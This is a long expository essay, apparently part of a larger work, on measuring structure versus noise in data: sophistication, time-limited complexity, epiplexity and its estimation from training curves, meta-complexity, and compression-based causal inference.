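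Koppel's definition avoids this by using the shortest description of each model, but it can underfit. Bloem and colleagues take a universal machine and stop it after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. This time-limited machine always halts, so it counts as a total program, and it can still run the shortest program for any ordinary string. Suppose a text has a complexity of 320,000 bits, and a natural two-part code uses 20,000 bits for grammar and vocabulary and 300,000 for the rest. If the time-limited machine takes 500 bits to describe, it can serve as the model, with the whole 320,000-bit program as its input. The code is only 500 bits longer, but the grammar and vocabulary now count as noise. On some universal machines, this model determines the sophistication of every ordinary string.

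The opposite failure is overfitting. Other universal machines penalize every model except those that fit only a single string. If the penalty exceeds the slack, only those models remain, so the sophistication of any string is about equal to its complexity, and even coin flips count as pure structure. The machine constant is harmless when measuring total complexity, but here it can determine which models qualify, and a small change in that list can change the result by thousands of bits.

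Vereshchagin and Shen describe a further difficulty with the content of the models. Suppose a program lists all strings of complexity at most m, and we cut the list into blocks whose sizes are the powers of two that add up to the list's length. The block that contains x is often as good a model of x as any other model of the same complexity. But the first few binary digits of the list's length are enough to find the block, so its description is information about how many programs halt. If x is a digitised old recording, we hope the model will contain the music and leave the scratches as noise. Instead, two different recordings could have the same model, which Vereshchagin and Shen write "looks like a failure".

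### Why nobody can exhibit a highly sophisticated string

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but we can't prove that any particular string is one of them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* derives this from a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any specific string has a complexity above L bits. Otherwise a short program could search the proofs for a string with a complexity above a billion bits and print it, so the string would have a short description after all. The same contradiction makes Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. A string's complexity is at least its sophistication, up to a constant, so the theorem also limits what we can prove about sophistication. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, far less than the size of a large neural network.

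It is also hard to prove that a model is good. To show that a set is a sufficient statistic for complex data, we would need to prove that no other description of the data is much shorter. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that someone who found a model with negligible deficiency would have no way to convince others that the deficiency was negligible.

### Replies

One reply is to use the whole structure function instead of a single number. Changing the universal machine changes the complexity of every set by at most the machine constant, so the curve moves sideways by no more than that. A drop of thousands of bits at a high complexity would therefore appear on both machines, even if a definition with a fixed slack gave very different results. This answers the charge of instability, but not the example of the time-limited machine. For the text in that example, the curve reaches its minimum total,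 to within about 500 bits, once the model can use 500 bits. The same happens for any data that a program of nearly minimal length can produce in a feasible time, so the curve shows hardly any structure in ordinary data.

Another reply is to exclude the unnatural models. Vereshchagin and Shen discuss "strong" models, which a short total program can compute from the data. If a string consists of a meaningful first half and a random second half, the set of all strings with the same first half is a strong model, while a block from the list of simple strings may not be. Requiring models to be strong therefore excludes some of the sets that contain only information about halting. But for some strings, this requirement can also exclude every model that achieves the best fit at a given complexity.

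Statisticians usually avoid the problem by choosing a class of models and a code for them in advance. If we consider only sets of strings with a fixed number of heads, the biased coin's string has ten bits of structure, and the time-limited universal machine is excluded. This makes the separation well defined, but it depends on the class. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi provide some support for this practice in *Algorithmic Statistics*, where they show that a summary is sufficient in the usual probabilistic sense exactly when it is, with high probability, an algorithmic sufficient statistic. When data come from a source in a known class, a summary based on the older statistical theory keeps largely the same information as one based on Kolmogorov's proposal.

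Bloem and colleagues call their case against any objective separation informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. But their counterexamples show that, under the definitions they examine, the boundary the shortest description draws between model and noise depends on the choice of universal machine. The time-limited universal machine also relies on an extremely long time limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore keeps the two-part code but restricts the models to those that a learner with limited computation can use.

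## How limited computation changes what counts as structure

Marcus Hutter has suggested a way in which a gigabyte of Wikipedia might shrink to a few kilobytes. If physics is computable, a program could simulate the universe from its beginning, go to an address in space and time where a copy of the text exists, and print it. The laws of physics and the starting conditions might be short, and so might the address. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so picking out one cubic metre during one second takes only 326 bits. (If quantum events have random outcomes, the address would also have to specify every outcome that affected the text, which could make it far longer.)

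This program would literally contain a model of the source, because it would contain the laws behind everything that produced the text. But it would include no English grammar or facts about history, which would appear only while it ran, in the simulated people who wrote the articles. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, such programs may exist for natural data, but probably no physically possible observer would have enough computing power to run them. If the shortest description of Wikipedia is a program like this, it has little to do with what a reader or a neural network learns from the text.

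### Charging programs for their running time

One remedy is to count slow programs as longer. Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity does this by adding a bit for each doubling of the running time. A search method that Levin published in 1973 makes the same trade-off between length and time. In round k, it runs every program of ℓ bits, for each ℓ up to k, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets. A 20-bit program that needs 2^20 steps finishes in round 40. By the end of that round, the search has used fewer than 2^41 steps, or about 2.2 trillion.

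If a problem's answers are quick to check, Levin's search takes at most a constant multiple of the time any given method takes to solve it. But the constant doubles with each additional bit in the method's program. If the program in the example had 100 bits instead of 20, the search could take 2^121 steps, or 84 billion years at 10^18 steps per second.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior applies the same idea to prediction. It replaces Solomonoff's universal probability with a weighting in which doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Because this weighting is computable, Putnam's recipe still produces a sequence that the speed prior fails to predict.

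Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so the penalty for slow programs is small. If Hutter's program took 10^120 steps to simulate the universe, the penalty would be 399 bits, or 50 bytes, and the program could still be the best description of Wikipedia. A fixed limit on running time would exclude it. However, some programs are short and fast but still useless to a learner because nobody can find them.

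### Short, fast programs that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. It is secure if no feasible test can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Theorists usually take "feasible" to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Any feasible program can serve as a test. For example, if a sorting program that makes random choices ran measurably slower with the generator's output than with real coin flips, its running time would distinguish the two. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes all such tests exactly when no feasible method can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

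JAX, a software library for machine learning, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator like this stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and the program that prints it runs quickly. But someone who has seen the first half of the output can't predict the second half. Trying every seed would take up to about 10^77 attempts, and if the generator is secure, there is no feasible shortcut. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

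For any feasible learner, then, the million bits are noise, although both Kolmogorov's measure and Levin's class them as simple.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed measures that agree with the learner in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026. They start from a random variable X, which stands for the data before anyone has seen them, instead of a single string. A model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps, where n is the length of the data in bits. It can calculate the probability of any string it receives, and it can turn random bits into samples with those probabilities. Let P* be the model that minimises the expected length of a two-part code,

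|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are the two parts of this shortest code:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is at least the Shannon entropy of X. It is at most n plus a constant, because a very short program can assign every n-bit string the probability 2^−n. A larger time limit never increases the sum, but it can increase either part. If X is n fair coin flips, the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. If X is equally likely to be 0101… or 1010…, both are small.

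Finzi and colleagues prove that adding a time limit to sophistication makes it constant for all strings, because a time-limited universal machine can serve as the model for every string. Requiring models to calculate probabilities prevents this. The machine would have to add up the weights of all the inputs that print a given string. A program that could do this quickly could also distinguish pseudorandom strings from coin flips, since pseudorandom strings have short inputs and coin flips almost never do. No such program exists if pseudorandom generators are secure.

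The central theorem concerns a generator G that stretches k random bits into n bits, when feasible tests have an advantage of at most ε. For polynomial time limits,

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c and S(G) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as n coin flips, although its Shannon entropy is at most k bits, and it has almost no epiplexity.

The proof uses compression as a test. Any fast model P saves at least t bits on a string when it gives that string a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more. As with any code fixed in advance, n coin flips produce such a string with a probability of at most 2^−t. Checking whether P saves this much on a string is a feasible test, so the generator's output passes it with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these bounds for t from 1 to n limits the expected saving to about 1 + nε bits. The time-bounded entropy is therefore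 close to n, and because the whole two-part code is at most n + c bits long, hardly any bits remain for the model.

The definition limits the time a model takes to run, but not the time a learner would need to find it. If someone fixes the seed in advance, X is always the same string, and the best model is a program that stores the seed. The proof that data with unbounded epiplexity exist relies on the same kind of hidden key. The data pair inputs with outputs of a cryptographic function, and the efficient model stores the function's key, which no feasible learner could recover from examples. The theorem guarantees only that epiplexity can grow like the logarithm of n, which Finzi and colleagues call very modest. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as static and independent of how learning is carried out. The published estimates are closer to actual learning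 because they include the computation used in training.

### Estimating both quantities from training curves

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Because counting every weight would greatly exaggerate how much a large network has learned from a small dataset, they instead encode the training run, in two ways.

The simpler estimate uses a prequential code, which encodes both the training data and the final weights. To isolate the weights, the researchers subtract the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same data. The difference is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is zero for random data, because the loss stays flat, and small for very simple data, because the loss drops at once. It can be large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

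The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a teacher network on real data and a student network only on examples that the teacher generates. The sender and receiver both have the student. Any typical example from the teacher will do, so the sender doesn't have to encode its random details. The message for each example needs only about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, and together these messages form an explicit code for the student's weights.

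Under either method, the time limit covers both training the network and using it to encode the dataset. The researchers train networks of many sizes, find the shortest two-part code for each time limit, and report the length of each part.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the prequential estimate. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result need not be an upper limit on anything. It also relies on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity that fails when programs have a time limit, so a program of the estimated length might exist but run too slowly. The prequential figure is usually several times the requential one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order, though the researchers say this is not guaranteed. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding and shares some of its weaknesses. Both cover only one family of networks and training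 methods, with imperfectly tuned settings and a limited number of sizes. The researchers expect large differences between datasets to remain despite these errors.

Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for the epiplexity that a dataset approaches as computation grows, using published measurements of how loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens of text (the word fragments that language models read), the formula and their constants give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, compared with about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. Even for text, epiplexity is only about 3% of the total code length, and the rest is time-bounded entropy.

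### The same effort with different results

Elementary cellular automata provide a cleaner test, because the source is completely known. Each is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any one of them.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules, using networks with up to nine layers and 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

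| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Its old value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so the final row is the initial row moved 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly with more computation. For all three rules, the initial row completely determines the final one, so the final row has zero Shannon entropy given the initial one. The rules also have equally short descriptions and take the same effort to simulate, so only a measure that accounts for the learner's computation can distinguish them.

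The order of the data also matters to a learner with limited computation. In Shannon's theory, the information in X followed by Y equals the information in Y followed by X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for time-bounded entropy if Y is a one-way function of a random X that gives every X a different Y. Encoding Y after X takes almost no extra bits, but encoding X after Y takes a number of extra bits that exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe to be one-way. The networks reached the ideal loss when predicting forwards but not backwards.

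They then trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on a large collection of online chess games, using two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so a network predicting the moves had to work out how the game could have reached it. With enough computation, the position-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

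The researchers also fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter network from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The board-first network did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions. But the judging examples began with a board, like that network's training data, so the familiar format may explain part of the advantage.

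### Why predicting can be harder than producing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2023 that predicting text can take more ability than producing it. One of his examples was a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict the primes, a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough.

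Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example that Ilya Sutskever gave in 2019. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story, a model must infer it from the evidence. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards, without solving the case.

Their induction experiments reproduce this situation by hiding part of the source's input from the model. In one, the source ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 random cells. The transformer was given the initial row with up to five cells missing and had to predict the final row. With h cells hidden, its loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect from a network that tries all 2^h possibilities and eliminates those that conflict with the part of the final row it has already received. Epiplexity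 rose with the number of hidden cells.

The other experiment had no such exponential barrier. The source generated a random table giving the chances of moving from each of eight symbols to the next, and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The transformer received the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the visible entries and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The source has the whole table, so it never estimates anything. The transformer's final loss matched the best achievable with both methods together. Epiplexity was higher when the source hid part of the table than when it hid all or none of it.

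These networks needed longer programs than the source did. Finzi and colleagues suspect that this difference in length can be arbitrarily large, even when the model is allowed more computation than the source, but they have not proved it. With unlimited computation, the difference disappears because a short program can try every possible hidden input.

### More structure than the source contains

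A learner with limited computation may need extra structure even when nothing is hidden. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells with a simple rule for which cells live or die at each step. The rule produces stable blocks, oscillators, and small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid. Someone with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly, while someone with less time can recognise the patterns and learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. The second method takes less computation but needs a much longer description.

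Finzi and colleagues tested this trade-off with rule 54 over 64 steps. Some transformers predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter code, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, transformers that wrote out every fourth row gave the shorter code, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out fewer rows gave no advantage.

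Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had learned about gliders and collisions, while the others had learned to apply the rule itself. The code lengths fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't examine the networks' internal workings. The researchers also consider the sudden drop unusual. For natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

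AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, shows the same contrast on a larger scale. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could describe a search that gives perfect play, but that search would take too much computation to run. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters, which it learned by playing against itself.

A learner without enough computation to use the shortest program has to find regularities it can use, so good compression is better evidence of usable structure under a time limit than in the ideal theory. But those regularities may not describe how the source works, which weakens the argument that good compression requires a model of the source. A network could predict rule 54 fairly well from a catalogue of gliders without containing a statement of the rule.

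### What the bits are about

Epiplexity measures how much information a model contains, regardless of what that information is about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore distinguishes the length of a learner's best model from the information that the learner's internal state carries about the environment's hidden structure. Researchers can calculate the second quantity only when they know that structure, as they do in an artificial benchmark. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) adds that epiplexity depends on what the learner already has. Data from a market simulator may have high epiplexity, but the value can fall sharply if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

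A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful for a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, examined an easier-to-compute substitute for epiplexity that other researchers had designed as a training objective for image networks. They constructed two representations of the same images with identical scores. A simple classifier could sort the images perfectly using one representation but could do no better than chance using the other.

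Vivekananda and colleagues found a related mismatch in networks they trained on 1.28 million photographs. Their own alternative training goal produced representations that were much easier to predict from parts of the image. It reduced the prediction error by 84%, compared with 19% for a version of the substitute score. Yet a simple classifier identified only 3.3% of images correctly from these representations, and 7.0% from those produced with the substitute score. This is evidence against the substitute score, but it doesn't test Finzi and colleagues' figures, because they estimate epiplexity differently.

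### When efficient compression and efficient learning imply each other

Epiplexity describes the best model that runs within a time limit. Meta-complexity, a branch of computer science, studies the harder question of whether anyone can find such a model in reasonable time. A typical problem is to decide whether a given string has a program of at most s bits that prints it within t steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what is known about how such problems relate to learning.

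They compare five learning tasks, each at least as hard as the next:

- predicting the next block of any sequence that a short, fast program generates with random bits
- learning to generate samples from an unknown distribution, given examples
- learning to classify nearly as well as the best small circuit of logic gates, even with unreliable labels
- learning any small circuit from examples, with permission to ask for further labels
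- doing slightly better than chance on typical small circuits, from examples alone

A recent theorem in the survey gives a sufficient condition for the first task, and therefore for all five. If a fast algorithm could distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all, an efficient version of Solomonoff's predictor would exist. The algorithm would only have to recognise compressible strings, not find the programs that compress them.

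The proof uses a known method for sampling likely continuations of a string. The method's running time grows exponentially with the string's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits a fast description needs compared with the shortest description of any speed. A long history can have a lot of depth, so the predictor cuts it into blocks. It gives candidate programs all the earlier blocks as input that doesn't count toward their length, and requires them to reproduce only the beginning of the current block. If the source has a description of s bits, the total depth of the data is at most about s bits. With enough blocks, most of them therefore have very little depth, and the sampling is fast.

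The efficient predictor needs much more data than the ideal one. Halving the permitted error multiplies the theorem's data requirement by 64, compared with 4 in the classical version.

This is consistent with Mazor and colleagues' result that a fast, optimal compressor may give no fast predictor, because their compressor only has to work on one kind of data. The theorem assumes an algorithm that recognises short, fast programs behind every kind of data, including pseudorandom strings, so the algorithm would break every pseudorandom generator. Goldberg and colleagues show that even the weakest of the five tasks is impossible if one-way functions exist. So if cryptography is secure, no efficient learner can have any of these general guarantees.

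In the other direction, a learner that predicts well becomes a compressor through arithmetic coding. But learning is not known to give back everything that the theorem assumed. The survey connects the weakest learning task to estimating complexity on typical strings, while the theorem requires an algorithm that works on all of them. It is also unknown whether an efficient way of estimating time-bounded complexity would make most instances of the problems in NP easy. (NP is the large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.)

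Goldberg and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the success of practical machine learning. The five tasks cover every small circuit or every short, fast source, including those that cryptographers design to be unlearnable. Learning from a narrower range of sources may well be feasible, but guaranteeing it requires assumptions about the data.

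## Why codes of equal length can disagree about causes

Even a learner with unlimited data and computation could find the best possible code and still be wrong about the source, because rival accounts of a source can give exactly the same code length. Some rivals differ only in how they calculate. A program can look up a probability in a table or work it out from a formula, and three different codes for the same coin flips all came to 474.4 bits. Others differ in their hidden variables, like the machine whose extra coloured wheel had no effect on its output. Still others differ in what causes what. These causal differences matter most in practice, because people rely on causal accounts when they decide what to change.

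### An infection and a test

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have an infection, and a test is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient is infected. Let X be 1 if a patient is infected and Y be 1 if the test is positive. The two outcomes in which X and Y match each have probability 0.45, and the other two each have probability 0.05.

An encoder can first send whether a patient is infected (X), which takes one bit, and then the test result (Y), which takes 0.469 bits on average, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It can also send Y first. Half the tests are positive, so Y takes one bit. X then takes 0.469 bits on average, because 90% of patients with a positive test and 10% of those with a negative test are infected. Both orders therefore take 1.469 bits per patient on average. The code lengths are also equal for each individual patient, because both orders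 give every pair of values the same probability, so more records of the same kind can't make one order shorter than the other.

Suppose a clerk sets Y to 1 by writing "positive" on every form, whatever the test showed. If infections cause test results, half the patients are still infected. If test results caused infections, 90% of them would be. The original records could also arise without either variable causing the other, if X and Y both copy a hidden fair bit, each with 94.7% accuracy.

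| Causal account | Bits per patient | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.469 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 1.469 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden bit causes both | 1.469 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two accounts give codes of equal length only when nobody interferes. If X causes Y and the data include patients whose results the clerk overwrote, the correct account needs one bit to encode whether each of these patients is infected. The account in which Y causes X needs 1.737 bits on average, because it gives infection a probability of 90%. After 20 such patients, it has used about 15 extra bits, which corresponds to odds of more than 20,000 to one against it. Compression can therefore reveal causes when the data record the results of experiments.

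### Markov equivalence

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects, and no loops. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, set out the usual link between such a graph and the data. If the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables, then each variable is independent of the variables it doesn't affect, once we know its parents. This is the causal Markov condition. It implies that the probability of all the variables together is a product with one factor for each variable:

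P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ).

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. Suppose an infection causes a fever, and the fever keeps a person at home. Infection and absence are then related, but they become independent once we know whether the person has a fever. If we reverse both arrows, so that absence causes fever and fever causes infection, the graph implies the same independence. So does a graph in which fever causes both infection and absence. All three graphs can fit exactly the same distributions.

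In a graph where infection and heatstroke both cause fever, the two causes are independent in the whole population, but among people with a fever, those without heatstroke are more likely to have an infection. Observations can therefore determine the direction of some arrows. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases in which two unconnected variables both cause a third.

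Even this requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out coincidental independences. A drug might raise blood pressure through one mechanism and lower it by exactly the same amount through another, so that the data show no relation between the drug and blood pressure. Janzing and Schölkopf explain that such cancellations have probability zero if each factor is set independently.

With only two related variables, X and Y, any joint distribution can be factored as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), so factoring it doesn't show which variable is the cause. As Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf point out in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025), even data from several environments can't identify more than the Markov equivalence class unless we restrict the possible distributions or know which variables changed. In a two-part code, the graphs in a class can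 all encode the data equally well, so any reason to prefer one has to come from the length of the model.

### Whether the true direction has a shorter description

Janzing and Schölkopf argue that the model is usually shorter in the true causal direction. They start with single objects, such as texts or genomes, instead of repeated measurements. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits we save in describing one when we already have the shortest description of the other. If this number is well above zero, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that one string influenced the other or that something else influenced both.

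In one of their examples, two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits. The match suggests copying, unless the digits are those of π. That string is so simple that the two people share very little information, and both could have thought of it independently. Background knowledge also matters. Any two human genomes have a great deal in common, so evidence that two people are closely related has to come from what their genomes share beyond a description of the human genome in general.

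The algorithmic Markov condition applies this idea to a whole graph. It requires that once we have the shortest description of a string's parents, the strings that it doesn't affect save no further bits in describing it, up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*),

again up to a constant, where paⱼ* is the shortest description of the parents of xⱼ. They derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its parents and an extra input of its own. The extra inputs must share no information with one another. The mechanisms must be independent too, so if the same complicated rule appears at two places in the graph, there has to be a further causal link that explains the similarity. Janzing and Schölkopf defend the use of programs by appealing to the view that a computer can simulate every physical process.

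The algorithmic Markov condition doesn't determine the causal direction between two strings. Describing x and then y takes K(x) + K(y|x*) bits, and describing y and then x takes K(y) + K(x|y*) bits, which is the same total up to a constant for all strings. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the condition therefore identifies only a Markov equivalence class, and that choosing within the class requires a further postulate.

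Janzing and Schölkopf add a further postulate about the description of the distribution instead of the data. They accept a graph only if the shortest description of the joint distribution is as long as the shortest descriptions of its separate factors added together. A cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect should be unrelated, so if P(X) and P(Y|X) share information, something must have coordinated them.

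At the clinic, both directions use the same two numbers, 50% and 90%, so the postulate gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose instead that 30% of patients are infected. The forward description needs the infection rate, 30%, and the test's accuracy, 90%. The reverse description needs the share of positive tests, 34%, and the chances of infection after a positive and a negative test, 79.4% and 4.5%. These three numbers depend on one another because they all follow from the original two. If someone changed the share of positive tests to 50% and kept the other two fixed, the test would appear to be right for 95% of infected patients and only 82% of the others. If the source worked backwards, the test would be equally accurate in both groups only by coincidence.

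In the paper's example, the cause has two values and the effect follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the cause. The forward description specifies the curves' midpoint μ, the shift λ and the width σ. In the reverse direction, the distribution of the effect has two peaks and depends on all three numbers. The probability of each value of the cause given the effect depends on μ and λ/σ², so the reverse description repeats information. If each of these quantities takes 20 bits, the forward total is 60 bits and the reverse total is 100. The reverse total cannot exceed about twice the forward total, because a program can compute each of the two reverse factors from the joint distribution.

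Nobody can compute the complexities that the postulate compares. Janzing and Schölkopf also note that the true probability of an event might be an uncomputable number, whose description would never end, so they suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses minimum description length as a computable substitute for these complexities, and assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

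Wendong and colleagues describe a reasonable model that the postulate rules out. Let X follow a bell curve with width σ, and let Y equal X plus noise that also has width σ. The distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X both contain σ, so the postulate rules out "X causes Y". Janzing and Schölkopf would look for a further link that explains the shared number. When no graph satisfies the postulate, they suspect a hidden common cause, biased data selection or a causal loop.

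The postulate is therefore a claim about how sources arise. It is plausible when separate processes produce the cause and the mechanism, as with an infection and a test, but less so when evolution or an engineer has adjusted the two to suit each other.

### Reusing a mechanism in several environments

Data from several environments can increase the difference in model length. Suppose ten cities use the same test but have different infection rates. A forward model, from infection (X) to test result (Y), needs ten infection rates and two numbers for the test, one for infected people and one for everyone else, or 12 in all. A reverse model needs three numbers for each city, or 30 in all, because the share of positive tests and the chance of infection after each result generally change from city to city. A positive test means a 90% chance of infection where half the people are infected, but only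 a 50% chance where one in ten is. At ten bits per number, the forward model is 180 bits shorter. If the ten cities had different values of P(Y) but the same P(X|Y), the reverse model would be shorter.

Log loss alone doesn't measure this saving, since both models give every patient the same probabilities. Wendong and colleagues illustrate this with two machines that compute the same function. The machines operate in two contexts, but the right answer depends only on the input. One machine stores a neural network for the first context and refers back to it for the second. The other uses a single elaborate network for both. Their outputs are always the same, so their log losses are too, even though only the first machine reuses a mechanism. Minimising log loss alone therefore doesn't favour the first machine.

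Wendong and colleagues therefore select the program that minimises the combined length of the data and the program, and they use it to define causation. X "algorithmically causes" Y if the program contains a step of the form "if X equals this, then Y equals that" and no step in the opposite direction. Causation in this sense is a property of the selected program, not of the data, and they consider the true causal graph ill-defined in their setting.

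The result depends on which programs the coding scheme allows. A program for the reverse direction could store the 12 forward numbers and use Bayes' rule to calculate the 30 reverse ones. It would be only slightly longer than the forward program, but it would still contain the forward mechanism. Wendong and colleagues restrict the form of the programs but still allow them to express every distribution at a given precision. They prove that if the scheme stores every factor as a table, separate factors take far less space than one table of the whole distribution as the variables become more numerous or more precise, provided that one variable depends on only some of the others. But a scheme that always stores the whole distribution as a table gives all models the same length, so length provides no basis for choosing between them.

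They also calculate how many bits it takes to assign mechanisms to environments. Suppose there are 18 available mechanisms and ten environments. Naming a mechanism separately for each environment takes 41.7 bits. Listing the mechanisms in use and then assigning them to environments takes 18.3 bits for two mechanisms, 33.2 for four and 42.6 for seven, so it saves space only if enough environments share mechanisms.

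Their first experiment used these numbers of mechanisms and environments. X was a count from 0 to 17 whose average varied between environments, and Y was X plus noise that followed the same rule in all of them. Each environment supplied ten data points. The researchers made three versions of the data, with two, four and seven different distributions for X. When they minimised only log loss, they tended to select the true number of distributions and sometimes more, but when they minimised total code length, they tended to select a smaller set that still fitted well. For the data with seven distributions, the selected number rose as they added data points. They considered only programs in which X causes Y, so the experiment tested how many mechanisms a short code keeps, not the direction of causation.

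In the second experiment, Y was a multiple of X plus noise, with five environments and ten data points in each. The forward model needs eight different numbers to describe all five environments exactly. A reverse model can fit each environment equally well, but it needs 11. With so little data, the shortest total code used fewer than eight, which simplified even the true model. The code also counts each bit of the model twice, as a simple way to mark the end of the model for the decoder, and this favors models with few mechanisms even more strongly.

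Wendong and colleagues concede that the method loses its advantage with unlimited data, because log loss then dominates the total. In the ten-city example, the forward model would still be 180 bits shorter after a billion patients, but the whole code would be more than a billion bits long, so an engineer who compared only bits per patient would not notice the difference.

### When two good models must share a hidden variable

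Two learners who disagree about causes might still have to agree about hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the relation between X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a hidden variable that makes the two observations independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he chose.

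Alice's latent has to satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent if the observations are the detailed states of two regions that are not too close together. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other.

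The proof is short in the exact case. Given the value of Bob's latent, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Alice's latent from either observation, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once we know X₁, it gives no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent.

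Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result also holds approximately, and illustrate it with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

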